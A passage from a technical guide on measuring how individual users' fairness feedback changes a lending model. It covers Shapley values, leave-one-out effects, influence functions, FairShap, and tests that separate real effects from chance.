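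The baseline matters most when the model is less fair than whatever it replaces. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, the pooled suggestions made the model fairer, but its disparate impact of 0.814 was still below the 0.854 of the lender's own decisions. Some of the 115 people who counted as improving the model would probably not count if the baseline were 0.854. The model is the right baseline if the lender will deploy it anyway, and the lender's past decisions are the right baseline if it could keep deciding that way.

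Taka and colleagues compared each retrained model with the original one. Retraining also changed how much each training example counted, so some of the measured effect may be unrelated to what the user said. A cleaner baseline would be a model retrained in the same way on the same applications, but with the original model's predictions as the labels, as if the user had agreed with every decision.

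### How large a change must be

Percentage changes mislead when the starting value is close to zero, as with the precision gap for gender. The clearest case is conditional demographic disparity for age in the first study by Taka and colleagues, which started at 0.0004. When they pooled all marks and attribute weights, it rose by 404 percent, although the absolute change was less than 0.002. When they pooled the marks without the weights, it fell by 199 percent, because it crossed zero and ended at −0.0004. A percentage change can't be calculated when the starting value is exactly zero, like the AOD of the perfect model above.

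Percentages also make the measures hard to compare. DPR is usually close to 1 and AOD is usually close to 0, so the same change is a much larger percentage of AOD. In the second study, pooling the unfair marks moved both measures for gender by about 0.02 in the wrong direction, which was a change of 2 percent for DPR and 17 percent for AOD. Taka and colleagues took the larger changes in AOD as support for using it to evaluate fairness, but those changes are larger partly because they are divided by a smaller number.

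It is safer to report absolute changes and set a minimum change for each measure. The minimum has to be larger than the effect of a single decision. In a test set of 1,000 applications, half of them from women, one changed decision moves women's acceptance rate by 0.002. A minimum of 0.03 would rule out both the gain of about 0.01 in DPR for gender from pooling the unfair marks in the first study and the loss of 0.02 in the second. A developer therefore needs to classify the result on each measure as better, worse or not meaningfully changed.

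A measure that is already good leaves little room for improvement. The precision gap for gender in the first study started at 0.02, so no user could have reduced it by more than that. In the second study, DPR for gender started at 0.85, above the usual threshold of 0.8. A developer who requires improvement on such measures will fail users who leave a satisfactory result unchanged. It makes more sense to count such a measure against a user only if their feedback pushes it out of the acceptable range.

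### The last model or an average

The running average that Taka and colleagues used can hide an improvement. Suppose DPR starts at 0.76 and a user's six judgments produce models with DPRs of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78. The last model improves DPR by 0.02, but the average is 0.76, so their method would count this user as having made no improvement. Reordering the same judgments could also change the average without changing the last model's training data.

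The average smooths out erratic results, but it includes intermediate models that no lender would deploy. If the aim is to judge a user's complete feedback, the last model is the better choice. Retraining several times on all of that feedback and averaging the results would smooth out the erratic jumps without including the early steps.

### Three possible rules

After choosing the measures, the developer needs a rule for combining them. A strict rule flags users whose feedback improves none of the measures. A net-harm rule adds up gains and losses and flags anyone whose total is negative. A legal rule uses only the measures that the law requires.

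The table applies each rule to gender in the example above. The strict and net-harm rules use absolute changes in all four measures, weighted equally. For the legal rule, the table uses a hypothetical law that requires users to improve DPR.

| Effect of the feedback | Strict rule | Net-harm rule | Legal rule (DPR only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A: accepts 20 women who default | passes | flagged | passes |
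| User B: reverses A's change | passes | passes | flagged |
| User C: rejects 20 men who repay | passes | flagged | passes |
| User D: changes no decisions | flagged | passes | flagged |

The strict rule flags only D, who did no harm. A user passes by improving any one criterion, however much damage comes with it. The rule also covers only the criteria on its list. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another. So failing the strict rule shows only that a user improved nothing the developer checked.

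The net-harm rule flags A and C, but the result depends on how the developer weights the measures. A scores +0.33 on DPR, −0.17 on AOD and −0.33 on precision, for a total of −0.17. If the developer leaves out precision, A's total becomes +0.17 and A passes, while B is flagged. EOD and AOD both include the gap in true positive rates, so a change in that gap counts more than once. If the list includes several attributes, a large gain for gender can also offset a loss for older applicants.

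The legal rule is the simplest to defend to a regulator but covers only its short list. C passes under this rule, even though C's feedback achieves parity by taking loans away from creditworthy men without giving any woman a loan. This could easily happen in practice, because most of the unfair marks in the study by Nakao and colleagues concerned accepted citizens, and only 14 percent concerned rejected foreigners. Retraining on those marks could raise the ratio mainly by rejecting more citizens. Chen and colleagues tested eight technical methods for reducing bias on 44 prediction tasks and found that gains for disadvantaged groups generally came with losses for privileged ones. Developers should therefore look at each group's acceptance and error rates as well as the gap between them.

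Lenders also need to check what the law requires of them, because the 0.8 threshold's popularity in fairness research does not make it a rule of lending law. The threshold comes from US guidance on employment discrimination, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how it became a general convention in the field.

No single rule separates unhelpful feedback from harmful feedback, so a developer is better off testing for each separately. The strict rule can identify non-improving users if the developer fixes the list and the minimum change in advance. A second test can set a limit on how far any user's feedback may worsen each measure, regardless of gains on other measures. D would fail only the first test, and A would fail only the second.

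## Measuring the effect of one user's feedback

To test whether a user's feedback helped or did harm, a developer needs to know how much it changed each measure. That change depends on which other users' feedback the model learned from. Developers can define the effect in three main ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether the same user helped. They can approximate the effect when retraining the model costs too much.

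Let $v(S)$ be the value of a fairness measure after the developer retrains the model on the original data plus the feedback of the users in the set $S$. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ users, $v(\emptyset)$ is the value without feedback and $v(N)$ is the value for the pooled model. Lower is better for EOD and AOD, so the developer can negate them so that a positive effect always means an improvement.

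Suppose three users, A, B and C (unrelated to those in the previous section), review a model with a DPR of 0.70, and the developer retrains it on every combination of their feedback.

| Feedback used | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

### One user alone

The simplest method is to build a personalized model for each user and compare it with the model that had no feedback:

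$$\text{effect alone}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

This gives +0.04 for A, −0.02 for B and 0 for C, so B looks harmful and C looks useless. For $n$ users, it requires training the model $n+1$ times, once for each user and once without feedback.

Other users cannot mask an effect measured this way. But the result does not show what a person adds to a pool.

Taka and colleagues used weights to balance the feedback and the original data, which can also distort the comparison between personalized and pooled models. If the feedback and the original data have equal total weight in every retraining, one person's six judgments count for as much in a personalized model as all 58 people's judgments do in the pooled model. A developer who wants comparable figures should give each judgment the same weight in both models.

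### One user removed from the pool

The *leave-one-out effect* starts from the pooled model and takes one person's feedback away:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For B this is 0.80 − 0.74, or +0.06. For A it is +0.11 and for C 0. The calculation again requires $n+1$ trainings.

B's feedback lowers DPR without A's feedback but raises it with A's, because A and B help different groups. Suppose the attribute is age, and the lender accepts 42 percent of young applicants, 60 percent of the middle-aged and 44.4 percent of the old. DPR is 42/60, or 0.70. A's feedback raises the young to 50 percent, so the old now have the lowest rate and DPR is 44.4/60, or 0.74. B's feedback raises the old to 49.4 percent but also raises the middle-aged to 61.8 percent. Without A's feedback, the young still have the lowest rate, and DPR falls to 42/61.8, or 0.68. With A's feedback, the old have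 the lowest rate, and DPR rises to 49.4/61.8, or 0.80. A developer who dropped B because DPR fell in B's personalized model would deploy a model with a DPR of 0.74 instead of 0.80.

The leave-one-out effect is the right figure for a developer who wants to know what happens if only one person leaves the pool. It does not measure what happens if two people leave. All the feedback together raised DPR by only 0.10, but the three effects add up to 0.17 because the gain that requires both A and B is counted once for each of them.

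### When users agree

Leave-one-out effects can also be too small. Suppose the pool consists of A and a second person who gave the same feedback. If the developer keeps the total weight of the feedback fixed, two identical copies produce the same training data as one, so DPR is 0.74 with either person or both. Each person therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but a developer who removed everyone with an effect of 0 would remove both and lose the entire improvement, lowering DPR to 0.70.

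If every judgment instead adds its own weight, the second copy pulls the model further but cannot flip a decision that the first has already flipped. Removing one copy then often has a small effect, though not necessarily zero. The effect of removing any one person's feedback shrinks as more people agree. Such agreement is likely in practice, since many people in the first study by Taka and colleagues marked the same applications near the top of the list.

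*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes how removing one point from a cluster of similar training data may have little effect on a model, even when removing the whole cluster has a large one. The same problem arises with user feedback. The remedy is to find users who marked the same applications in the same way and remove their feedback together when measuring its effect. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) takes a related approach to data markets by clustering copied content before valuing it.

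### The average over all orders

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine that the users join the pool one at a time. Each user's Shapley value is the change they cause on joining, averaged over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

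The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the users in $S$ join before user $i$. Three users can join in six different orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0 |
| B, A, C | +0.12 | −0.02 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +0.11 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| C, A, B | +0.04 | +0.06 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +0.11 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.077 | +0.022 | +0.002 |

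B's feedback lowers DPR when added before A's and raises it when added after A's. The gains are larger, so B's average is positive. Before rounding, the three values add up to the total improvement of 0.10, which makes the Shapley value suitable for dividing credit. It is less suitable for predicting the result of a particular change, because it also averages over pools that the developer would never use, such as B's feedback alone.

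A Shapley value of 0 can mean that a user changes nothing in any pool, or that the user's large effects in different pools cancel out. A user's value also shrinks when others give the same feedback. Two people with A's feedback would get 0.02 each, and ten would get 0.004 each. All ten would fall below a minimum change of 0.03, even though their shared feedback raised DPR by 0.04.

The exact calculation needs $2^n$ trainings for $n$ users, which is 8 for three users and 1,024 for ten, but about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ for the 58 people in the first study by Taka and colleagues. Developers can instead average over a random sample of orders. Each order needs $n-1$ new trainings, since all orders share the same first and last models. For 58 users, 200 orders take 11,400 trainings.

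*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a shortcut called SubSample, which trains models on random subsets of one fixed size. For each item, it compares the average result of the models trained with it to the average of those trained without it, so every model helps estimate every user's effect. But because the pools are all the same size, a pool without a given user contains someone else instead. With pools of two, C would score −0.085, because the only pool without C contains both A and B. The distortion is much smaller with many users, but it still makes SubSample better for ranking people than for deciding whether someone's effect is above zero.

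Tossing a coin for each user to decide whether to include them avoids this problem. The average result with a user minus the average result without them then estimates their *Banzhaf value*, which is closely related to the Shapley value. In the example, the Banzhaf value is +0.0775 for A, +0.0225 for B and +0.0025 for C.

### FairShap and values for single judgments

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) introduces FairShap, which calculates how much each row of training data contributes to EOD and AOD without retraining the model. It measures these contributions on a *reference dataset*, which must include recorded outcomes and protected attributes. This can be a small dataset that represents the groups fairly or part of the lender's own data held out from training.

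The method first calculates $\Phi_{i,j}$, the Shapley value of training row $i$ for classifying reference applicant $j$ correctly. Averaging $\Phi_{i,j}$ over the reference applicants in group $a$ who repaid gives the row's contribution to that group's true positive rate, $\phi_i(\text{TPR}_a)$. Averaging over those who defaulted gives its contribution to correct rejections, from which the contribution to the false positive rate follows. With $a$ as the advantaged group and $b$ as the disadvantaged one,

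$$\phi_i(\text{EOD}) = \phi_i(\text{TPR}_a) - \phi_i(\text{TPR}_b)$$

$$\phi_i(\text{AOD}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi_i(\text{TPR}_a) - \phi_i(\text{TPR}_b)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi_i(\text{FPR}_a) - \phi_i(\text{FPR}_b)\right]$$

A positive value means that the row widens the gap in favor of the advantaged group. The AOD here is signed, so opposite gaps can cancel. FairShap also does not cover DPR. Its row values could be combined into a difference in acceptance rates but not a ratio, because Shapley values can be added and subtracted but not divided.

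FairShap is fast because it replaces the lender's model with a *nearest-neighbor model*, which classifies an applicant by the labels of the $k$ most similar training rows. For this model, a formula gives exact Shapley values without any retraining. It sorts the $M$ training rows by their distance from applicant $j$, starts with the farthest and works inward:

$$\Phi_{M,j} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_M = y_j]}{M}, \qquad \Phi_{i,j} = \Phi_{i+1,j} + \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]-\mathbf{1}[y_{i+1} = y_j]}{\max(k,i)}$$

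The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose $k = 1$, an applicant repaid, and the three training rows are labeled "accept", "reject" and "accept" from nearest to farthest. The farthest row gets 1/3. The middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1, or 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the model classifies this applicant correctly.

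The developer can value a user by adding up the values of that user's rows. If one person supplied the two nearest rows, the total is 5/6 − 1/6, or 2/3. If the developer instead treats the person as a single player who brings both rows at once, the person and the third row get 1/2 each, because the person's two rows and the third row would each classify the applicant correctly without the other.

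Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, argue for adding up the values of a person's individual judgments. They prove that this sum is the only valuation that meets a set of fairness conditions, including that one person's value must not depend on how others divide their data among accounts. Under the single-player method, people whose data bring diminishing returns can typically raise their total value by splitting the data between several accounts. But the sum counts training sets that contain only some of a person's judgments, so the single-player value is a better fit if the developer will include or exclude each person as a whole and knows that each has one account.

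In the example with A, B and C, the training set always includes the original data. FairShap also averages over training sets that lack most of the original data, so its values do not directly measure what feedback adds to an existing model.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested FairShap by using the row values as training weights for a gradient-boosted tree model. They used the German credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows average results over 50 random splits, before and after weighting by the values for AOD. Macro-F1 gives both classes equal importance, unlike accuracy, which mostly reflects the larger class.

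| | EOD | AOD | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 0.107 → 0.002 | 0.185 → 0.002 | 0.697 → 0.686 | 0.519 → 0.477 |
| German credit, age | 0.224 → 0.019 | 0.345 → 0.003 | 0.704 → 0.681 | 0.524 → 0.353 |
| Adult, sex | 0.451 → 0.001 | 0.278 → 0.001 | 0.803 → 0.790 | 0.680 → 0.683 |
| Adult, race | 0.164 → 0.007 | 0.106 → 0.007 | 0.803 → 0.802 | 0.682 → 0.683 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.158 → 0.019 | 0.199 → 0.036 | 0.666 → 0.663 | 0.662 → 0.659 |
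| COMPAS, race | 0.184 → 0.036 | 0.218 → 0.004 | 0.663 → 0.648 | 0.658 → 0.646 |

The smallest gaps probably make the models look better than they are. The researchers keep each gap's sign, so splits that favored men can cancel out splits that favored women in the average. For German credit by sex, the average EOD was 0.002 but its reported spread was 0.025, so a single model's gap was probably much larger than the average. For age in the same data, macro-F1 fell sharply, which suggests that the model became much worse at separating good risks from bad ones. A model that gives almost everyone the same decision has small gaps between groups for that reason alone.

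A much simpler method, which gives the same weight to all rows that share a group and label, did about as well on the Adult data when groups were defined by sex, with an EOD of 0.002 and an AOD of 0.001. Much of a row's value may therefore come from its group and label. In the German data, creditworthy women had higher values than creditworthy men. If the same holds for feedback, a user's total will partly reflect which applicants they reviewed.

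The researchers also deleted the rows with the worst values, which is closer to removing a user's feedback. They deleted rows in steps of 0.5 percent, up to 15 percent of the data, and trained 45,000 models to compare five ways of choosing the rows. FairShap made the models significantly fairer after removing about 5 percent of the COMPAS data and 10 percent of the German data. Influence functions, the method described next, did well on the Adult data but poorly on the other two datasets.

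In a further test with photographs of faces, the researchers used a small, balanced reference dataset to correct a model that classified sex. The difference in correct classification between men and women fell from 0.26 to 0.03, and accuracy rose from 0.772 to 0.799.

FairShap took 47.8 seconds on 100,000 rows with 18 attributes, so it could screen a very large number of users. But its values are exact only for the nearest-neighbor model, not for the model the lender deploys. The experiments also used ordinary training data, not people's judgments of fairness. A low total for a user is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to retrain without that user's feedback and check the result.

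### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. They suit models such as logistic regression, where the goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize a smooth total loss. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits row $z$.

Each row's *gradient*, $\nabla\ell$, describes how its loss changes as the parameters change. At the end of training, the gradients of all the rows (and of any penalty on large parameters) cancel out. Removing user $i$'s rows, $U_i$, upsets this balance, and the parameters shift. How far they shift depends on the *Hessian* $H$, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves. The leave-one-out effect is then approximately

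$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) \approx -\nabla v(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{z\in U_i}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

$\nabla v$ describes how the fairness measure changes with the parameters. The developer calculates $H^{-1}\nabla v$ once for each measure, multiplies it by the gradient of each feedback row, and adds up the results for each user. Adding users therefore takes almost no extra computation.

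Fairness measures are based on counts of decisions, and a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no decision, so $\nabla v$ is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth measure. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) replaces each group's acceptance rate with its average score from the model. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses a smooth approximation of the true positive and true negative rates, which covers EOD and AOD. It requires protected attributes only for a small validation set, which helps lenders who cannot collect them for all their training data. A smooth measure can still mislead, because if the scores of applicants who are already safely accepted go up, their group's average rises although no decision changes.

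Yao and Liu also estimate the effect of changing a label, which is what an "unfair" mark does. In logistic regression, a row with attributes $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ has the gradient $(p-y)x$. Changing the label from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) subtracts $x$ from this gradient, so the measure changes by about $\nabla v^\top H^{-1}x$. This is the estimated effect of the user objecting to a decision compared with agreeing with it on the same application, the cleaner baseline recommended earlier.

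Koh and colleagues tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing whole groups of rows. On each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups one at a time, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the data, and retrained a logistic regression model after each removal. The estimates put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect.

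In a further test, they estimated the effect of individual crowdworkers who wrote sentences for a language dataset of 392,702 examples. This is the closest of these experiments to measuring users. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the true effects, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. However, these tests measured predictions and losses, not fairness.

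### Where influence functions break down

The formula assumes that the Hessian stays the same after the removal. That is reasonable for a few rows among many, but less so for large or heavily weighted groups. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimate for a group had the wrong sign. This matters more than an error in size because it could cause a helpful user to be flagged as harmful.

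Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimated effect of each row separately. In logistic regression, they multiply the estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where the leverage $h$ measures how strongly the fit depends on that row. A leverage of 0.005 raises the estimate by about half a percent. If the developer counts a feedback row many times and its leverage rises to 0.5, the correction doubles the estimate. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1 to 5 percent of the data, the corrected estimates were much more accurate than the originals. The corrected and original estimates are similar when rows far outnumber parameters, as they do in most credit data.

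A *Newton step* also recalculates the Hessian without the user's rows. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports that this is substantially more accurate than either method above, especially for larger removals, as is a second rescaling that also accounts for the share of data remaining. With around 50 attributes, a Newton step takes a fraction of a second per user. But retraining such a small logistic regression is also quick, so approximation is mainly useful when there are very many users.

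Influence functions rely on the model having reached a minimum of its loss. A convex loss has only one minimum, but a neural network's loss is non-convex and has many, and training often stops before reaching one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) works around this by adding a small constant to the Hessian. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the accuracy of the estimates depends strongly on the network's depth, width and regularization.

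Newer methods take the derivative through the entire training process instead of only at its end. *MAGIC* (2025) uses this derivative, called a *metagradient*, to predict the effect of removing any set of rows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes these predictions as nearly perfect and reports that computing one metagradient takes about as much compute as one training run. Each quantity the developer wants to predict needs its own metagradient, so the compute required grows with the number of quantities, not the number of users.

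XGBoost, which Taka and colleagues used, builds decision trees by choosing which attribute to split on and where. These choices are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) adapts influence functions by assuming that the splits stay the same and only the values in the leaves change. Brophy and colleagues found this adaptation slower than retraining from scratch.

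The paper's own method, BoostIn, goes through the trees one by one and adds up how much a training row changes the score of an applicant in the same leaf. On 22 datasets and four tree programs, including XGBoost, it was more than 10,000 times faster than the earlier method and at least as accurate in most tests. It was worse than some alternatives at predicting the effect of changed labels, the task closest to measuring the effect of "unfair" marks.

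Brophy and colleagues also found a weakness in exact leave-one-out effects for trees. Removing a single row can change the splits, and the resulting effect may have little to do with the row's content. On average, removing the two rows with the largest leave-one-out effects changed the loss less than removing only the top one. A user who gave six judgments could therefore seem influential only because removing those judgments changed a split. Training the model repeatedly could help separate such accidents from real effects.

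### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how many times the developer can afford to retrain the model.

| Affordable trainings | Method |
|---|---|
| At least $2^n$, so up to about 10 users | Train on every combination and calculate all three effects exactly |
| Several thousand, and well above $2n+2$ | Measure each user alone and by leave-one-out, then estimate Shapley or Banzhaf values from random pools |
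| About $2n+2$ | Measure each user alone and by leave-one-out |
| Fewer than $n$ | Screen all users with an approximation, then retrain to check those it flags |

If training the model once takes 10 seconds, measuring each of 58 users both alone and by leave-one-out takes 118 training runs, or about 20 minutes. Estimating their Shapley values from 200 random orders takes about 32 hours, and estimating their Banzhaf values from 1,000 random pools takes under 3 hours. With 100,000 users, even leave-one-out would take more than 11 days.

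For screening, a Newton step suits logistic regression and metagradients suit neural networks. For trees, BoostIn uses the lender's own model, but the developer would have to adapt it to measure effects on group scores instead of prediction losses. FairShap already covers EOD and AOD but uses a different model from the lender's. None of these approximations can handle feedback on attribute weights in XGBoost, because that feedback changes a training setting rather than adding rows. Logistic regression, which Nakao and colleagues used, avoids this problem because a developer can change its weights directly.

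A developer who has to rely on one figure should use the leave-one-out effect if the feedback will go into a pooled model, and the effect of the user's feedback alone if each user will get a personalized model. Before removing several users from a pool, the developer should retrain once with all of them left out, because their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect.

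## Telling a real effect from chance

A user's measured effect on fairness can be due to chance. The test set holds only a sample of the people who might apply for a loan, training often involves random choices, and the order of the feedback can change the model. A user may also give too few judgments to represent their views. Before calling anyone's feedback unhelpful, a developer therefore needs to know how much measured fairness would vary by chance alone.

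### Error from the test set

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, worked out how much DPR varies from one sample of applicants to another. For two groups with acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n_1$ and $n_2$ test cases, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about

$$\text{SE}(\text{DPR}) \approx \text{DPR}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}}$$

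In their second study, Taka and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 applications and found a DPR of 0.85 for gender. If the model had accepted 60 percent of 500 men and 51 percent of 500 women, the standard error would be 0.049 and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.95. A test of this size is too small to show whether the model meets the usual threshold of 0.8. Besse and colleagues had the same problem with the German credit data, where the ratio by applicants' origin was 0.77 but the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87.

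EOD is even less certain, because it uses only the applicants who repay. If half of each group repays and the model accepts 80 percent of the men who repay and 70 percent of the women who repay, the EOD of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.04. Noise also biases EOD upward near parity, because the measure ignores the direction of the gap. If the true acceptance rates were both 75 percent, the measured gap would still average about 0.03, so a user whose feedback achieved parity would appear to have left some unfairness.

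Some groups are too small to test for unequal acceptance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be to count as evidence of it. If a model rejects half of all applicants, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected. If it rejects 90 percent, even a group with no acceptances must have at least 35 members. This matters for attributes with several groups, such as age, because small groups often have extreme rates by chance and can then determine DPR.

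Comparing a model before and after feedback is much more precise, because both versions are tested on the same cases. Only applicants whose decisions change affect the difference. Suppose that after the developer retrains on one user's feedback, 12 of the 500 women lose their loans and 8 others gain one, while the decisions on men stay the same. Women's acceptance rate drops to 50.2 percent and DPR falls by 0.013, roughly the average fall in the personalized models of the second study. If each changed decision were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (a *sign test* p-value of 0.50), so this result is no reason to call the user harmful. With 20 changed decisions, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least as uneven as 15 to 5.

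The standard error of this change in DPR is 0.015. It would have been about 0.07 if the developer had tested the two models on separate samples of 1,000.

When decisions change in both groups, a *paired bootstrap* is more convenient than a sign test. The developer draws a new sample from the test cases, with repeats allowed, recalculates the change in DPR, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the change varies. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applied this method to two versions of a classifier, with 1,000 test documents and 10,000 resamples, and repeated the comparison for models trained with five random seeds. It found no change in demographic parity that was consistent across the seeds.

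### Variation between training runs

Neither the sign test nor the bootstrap can show that the user caused the difference between two models, because training a model again on the same data can also change its decisions. The *random seed*, a number that sets the program's random choices, may determine a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

For *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained 50 neural networks in each of several settings. AOD varied widely between runs, mainly because of the order of the data, even though overall performance hardly changed. When networks saw the data in the same order but had different starting weights, their AOD followed nearly the same path during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when networks had the same starting weights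 but saw the data in different orders. Predictions were least stable for the groups with the fewest training examples.

The last examples a network sees have the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy from one group to another by reordering the data for one more pass. If a developer adds a user's feedback at the end of training, its position may therefore matter more than its content. Shuffling the feedback among the other examples, in a different order for each run, avoids this problem.

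Testing on more people does not remove this variation. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition system with six seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, whom the system served worst, varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. On speech similar to the training data, error rates differed by 0.04 points, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers enlarged their test set for accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for one fairness measure narrowed ninefold, but the variation between seeds barely changed.

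Not every system is so unstable. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a method for correcting bias in an early warning system with 20 seeds. The results for gender and residency were identical every time. For age, only the smallest group's results varied, with its false positive rate changing by up to 0.005. A developer has to measure the variation in their own model, because figures from other systems are a poor guide.

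Credit models may be among the stable ones. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the seed should hardly matter, and XGBoost makes random choices only if the developer has it sample rows or attributes. But identical results from every seed can give false reassurance, since a slightly different set of past loans might have produced a different model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by training 101 random forests, another type of tree model, on resampled versions of the COMPAS data. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, the forests split almost evenly between the two possible predictions. The average gaps between groups were still small. If resampling past loans changes a user's effect from helpful to harmful, the developer should not trust either result.

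This noise can easily hide the effect of a few training examples. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), Nguyen, Seo and Oh repeatedly trained small image classifiers with and without single images and ran a t-test on the difference. Even with only 500 training images, the average p-value was 0.69 when the starting weights varied and 0.49 when the order of the data varied. Their formula also treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent, which makes effects look more certain than they are. The effect of one user's six judgments among 70,000 loans would be even harder to detect, unless the developer gives them extra weight.

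The remedy is to train both versions of the model with several seeds and compare the averages. If DPR has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.006. Using the same seeds for both versions usually reduces the error further. In *LoRIF* (2026), models trained with and without an example share their starting weights and data order, and removing the example does not shift the other examples into different batches. The baseline recommended earlier has this advantage because only the labels differ.

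The developer must also fix, or at least know about, every source of randomness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that a common fairness tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs. The classifiers had fixed seeds, but the tool's own random choices used a seed that nobody had set.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found training examples that drastically changed the distribution of results across runs without necessarily changing the mean. A user's feedback could likewise make fairness less predictable without changing its average, so it is worth checking how much fairness varies between random seeds as well as its mean.

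### Too few judgments

Repeated training cannot make up for a lack of feedback. One participant in the first study by Taka and colleagues gave only six judgments. Suppose that 60 percent of the judgments a person would make are helpful and the rest are harmful, all by equal amounts. The chance that no more than three of the first six are helpful is 46 percent, and this generally helpful person would then look useless or harmful. With 60 judgments, the chance that no more than half are helpful falls to about 7 percent.

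The fixed order of the applications in the loan studies made this problem worse. Someone with good judgment about older applicants might never have reached one who was unfairly rejected. Showing each person a different random selection would prevent one unlucky order from affecting everyone, though six judgments would be no more informative than before.

### How many users would improve nothing by luck

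In the first study, Taka and colleagues checked DPR, EOD and AOD for three attributes in the personalized models, which gave nine outcomes per user. Suppose nobody's feedback had a real effect and each outcome was equally likely to get better or worse. If the nine outcomes were independent, a user would have a $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512, chance of improving none of them. The expected number of such users among 58 would be about 0.1, so even one or two would be surprising.

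The outcomes are not independent, though. All three measures change when the model accepts more of the women who repay, and most participants who lowered DPR for gender also lowered it for marital status and age. If the nine outcomes moved as three independent blocks, the chance of a user improving none of them would be $1/2^3$, or 1 in 8, and about seven of the 58 users would improve nothing by luck alone. If all nine moved together, 29 would.

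Requiring a minimum change raises these figures. Suppose each outcome is equally likely to get meaningfully better, get meaningfully worse or stay about the same. If the nine outcomes are independent, the chance that a user improves none of them is $(2/3)^9$, or 2.6 percent, which would be between one and two users. If the outcomes form three blocks, the chance is $(2/3)^3$, or 30 percent, which would be about 17 users.

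A few non-improving users are weak evidence that anything is wrong with their feedback. The even split that Nakao and colleagues found is just as ambiguous, since chance could produce it as easily as two groups of users with real and opposite effects. Developers can't distinguish these explanations by counting users, but they can by measuring the size of the effects, if they know how large the effects would be for feedback given without any thought.

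### Comparing a user with random feedback

A developer can check whether an effect is real or due to chance by generating random feedback and retraining the model on it. The procedure below is for a user who marked some decisions fair and others unfair.

1. Shuffle the user's marks among the applications that the user judged, keeping the number of "unfair" marks the same.
2. Retrain the model on the shuffled marks with several seeds, and average each fairness measure over the seeds.
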